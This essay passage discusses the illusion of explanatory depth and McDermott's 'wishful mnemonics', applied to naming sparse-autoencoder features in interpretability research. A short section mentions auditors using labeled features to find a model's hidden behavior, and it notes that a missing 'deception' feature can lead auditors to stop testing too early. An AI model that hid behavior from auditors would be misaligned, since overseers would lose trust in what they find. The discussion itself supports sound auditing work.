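People also overestimate how well they understand everyday devices, and often notice this only when they try to explain them. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. They then rated their understanding again.

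Participants rated their understanding higher before writing the explanations than afterward. The overestimate was larger for causal mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and later researchers have reported it in children, experts, and ordinary adults.

A similar test could be run on feature labels. A researcher could ask people to rate how well they understand a "coffee" feature, then have them explain which earlier activity makes it fire, what it adds to the model's activations, and how later layers use that. Few people could explain this from the label, so if they rated their understanding again, the second rating would probably be lower. This would measure whether they had overrated their knowledge of the mechanism, but someone who can't explain the mechanism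 could still predict accurately when the feature fires, which is enough for many purposes.

People may overrate their understanding of a device partly because they take a question about how it works to be about how to use it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to use it, not how radio waves carry the sound. Feature steering can lead to the same confusion. A researcher who can make a model write about coffee by turning up a feature knows how to use that feature, but may not know how it produces the effect.

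Easy access to information may also contribute. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know things they could easily look up or ask an AI about. Someone reading a circuit diagram can open any feature's page to see its examples, and so may feel familiar with dozens of features after reading only their labels.

It is less clear whether training protects people. Giffin and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which irrelevant statements about the brain made circular explanations more satisfying to novices but not to experts. But *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may have explanatory illusions too, because people's sense of understanding often doesn't match their actual understanding. An interpretability researcher probably knows more ways for a label to fail than a newcomer does, which should help if the researcher thinks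 of them while reading a diagram with a hundred labels.

### McDermott's complaint about program names

AI researchers worried about misleading names long before anyone labeled features. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott criticized colleagues for naming parts of their programs after abilities they hoped the programs would have. He called these names wishful mnemonics. In the best-known example, which Melanie Mitchell quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), a researcher names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and so assumes what he needs to prove. McDermott warns in the same passage, which *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces from Mitchell, that such a researcher may mislead many people, "most prominently himself".

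McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince people that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. The features that sparse autoencoders produce already fit the first half of this advice, because they come with numbers instead of names. The name "reasoning", which researchers gave to features after comparing math solutions with web text, closely parallels "UNDERSTAND". If the researchers had used only numbers, readers would have asked what else distinguished the two groups of texts.

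A more descriptive name can also solve the problem. In a passage on C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*, McDermott complains that an early program's name, "General Problem Solver", caused "needless excitement and distraction". McDermott thought its creators should have called it the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher", which describes its method without implying anything about its abilities. Similarly, "first-person planning phrases" is a duller but more accurate name than "reasoning" for some of the features in that study.

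McDermott also objected to less ambitious names. Paine's (2009) summary of his paper lists "theorem" and "is a", which McDermott discussed for three pages. Programmers used "is a" for links between items in a program's stored knowledge, such as the link from "dog" to "animal". Whatever an English speaker reads into the words, the link's effect depends only on how the rest of the program uses it. Likewise, a feature's label doesn't determine its role, which depends on how later layers use the feature's direction.

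McDermott's complaint applies only partly to feature labels. The researchers he criticized named programs for what they wanted them to do, but a labeler sees when a feature fires before naming it, so most labels start with some evidence. "Mentions of coffee and related terms", for example, is hardly wishful. The complaint applies best when a label goes beyond what the examples contain and names a mental process that might have produced them.

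The names of tests can mislead in the same way. Mitchell notes that researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure, though a benchmark usually covers only a narrow version of the skill. "Interpretability score" is a name of this kind. Features from models with random weights can score well, so a high score doesn't by itself show what a model has learned, though a reader who takes the name literally may think it does.

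### Names as handles and hypotheses

Features would be much harder to work with if researchers refused to name them. Nobody can find a feature in a dictionary of a million by remembering its number, and a circuit diagram labelled only with numbers would be almost unreadable. Names also help people learn. Giffin and colleagues cite a 2007 finding that adults learn new categories faster when those categories have names. In the Russian follow-up, students who had seen the name "Depathapy" remembered more of the story a week later, even though many had forgotten the name.

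That forgetting is a problem for proposals to guard against confirmation bias by using unfamiliar names. If people replace "Depathapy" with "disease" within a week, they may well remember sentiment_M as "sentiment".

Scientists often name things before they understand them, and even the "dormitive virtue" is easier to defend than Molière suggested. Giffin and colleagues point out that the medieval scholars he mocked used such terms for real powers inside a substance. On that reading, the student doctor was claiming that something in opium causes sleep. This was a poor explanation, but it was a reasonable hypothesis about where to look for the cause, and chemists later isolated morphine from opium.

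A feature label can play the same role. Someone who labels a feature "deception" proposes that one unit in the model responds to deception, and other researchers can test this with new texts and interventions. In a 2025 experiment separate from their work on the biography classifier, Marks and colleagues found that labeled features helped auditors find hidden behavior in a model. An inexact label can still help in this way, because auditors can confirm the behavior by testing the model itself.

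This defense works better for some uses than for others, and an overrated label does the most harm when it leads an auditor to stop investigating. If a misleading label points an auditor toward a problem that doesn't exist, further tests will usually reveal the mistake, and the auditor has lost some time. But an auditor who decides that a model is honest because no feature labeled "deception" fired may not run any further tests.

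Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that scientific explanations are always incomplete, so scientists should treat them as provisional and try to prove them wrong. Heck recommends formal models and preregistration, which means recording predictions before seeing the results. Both suit feature labels. A formal definition settles which texts a label covers, and a recorded prediction prevents the reader from reinterpreting the label afterward.

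An auditor can do this for a single feature in a few minutes, because Neuronpedia lets users run their own text through a model. The auditor writes ten short texts and, before running them, records whether they expect the feature to fire on each and how confident they are. For a feature labeled "coffee", the texts might include a café review that never uses the word, a Japanese sentence about espresso, and a description of a coffin.
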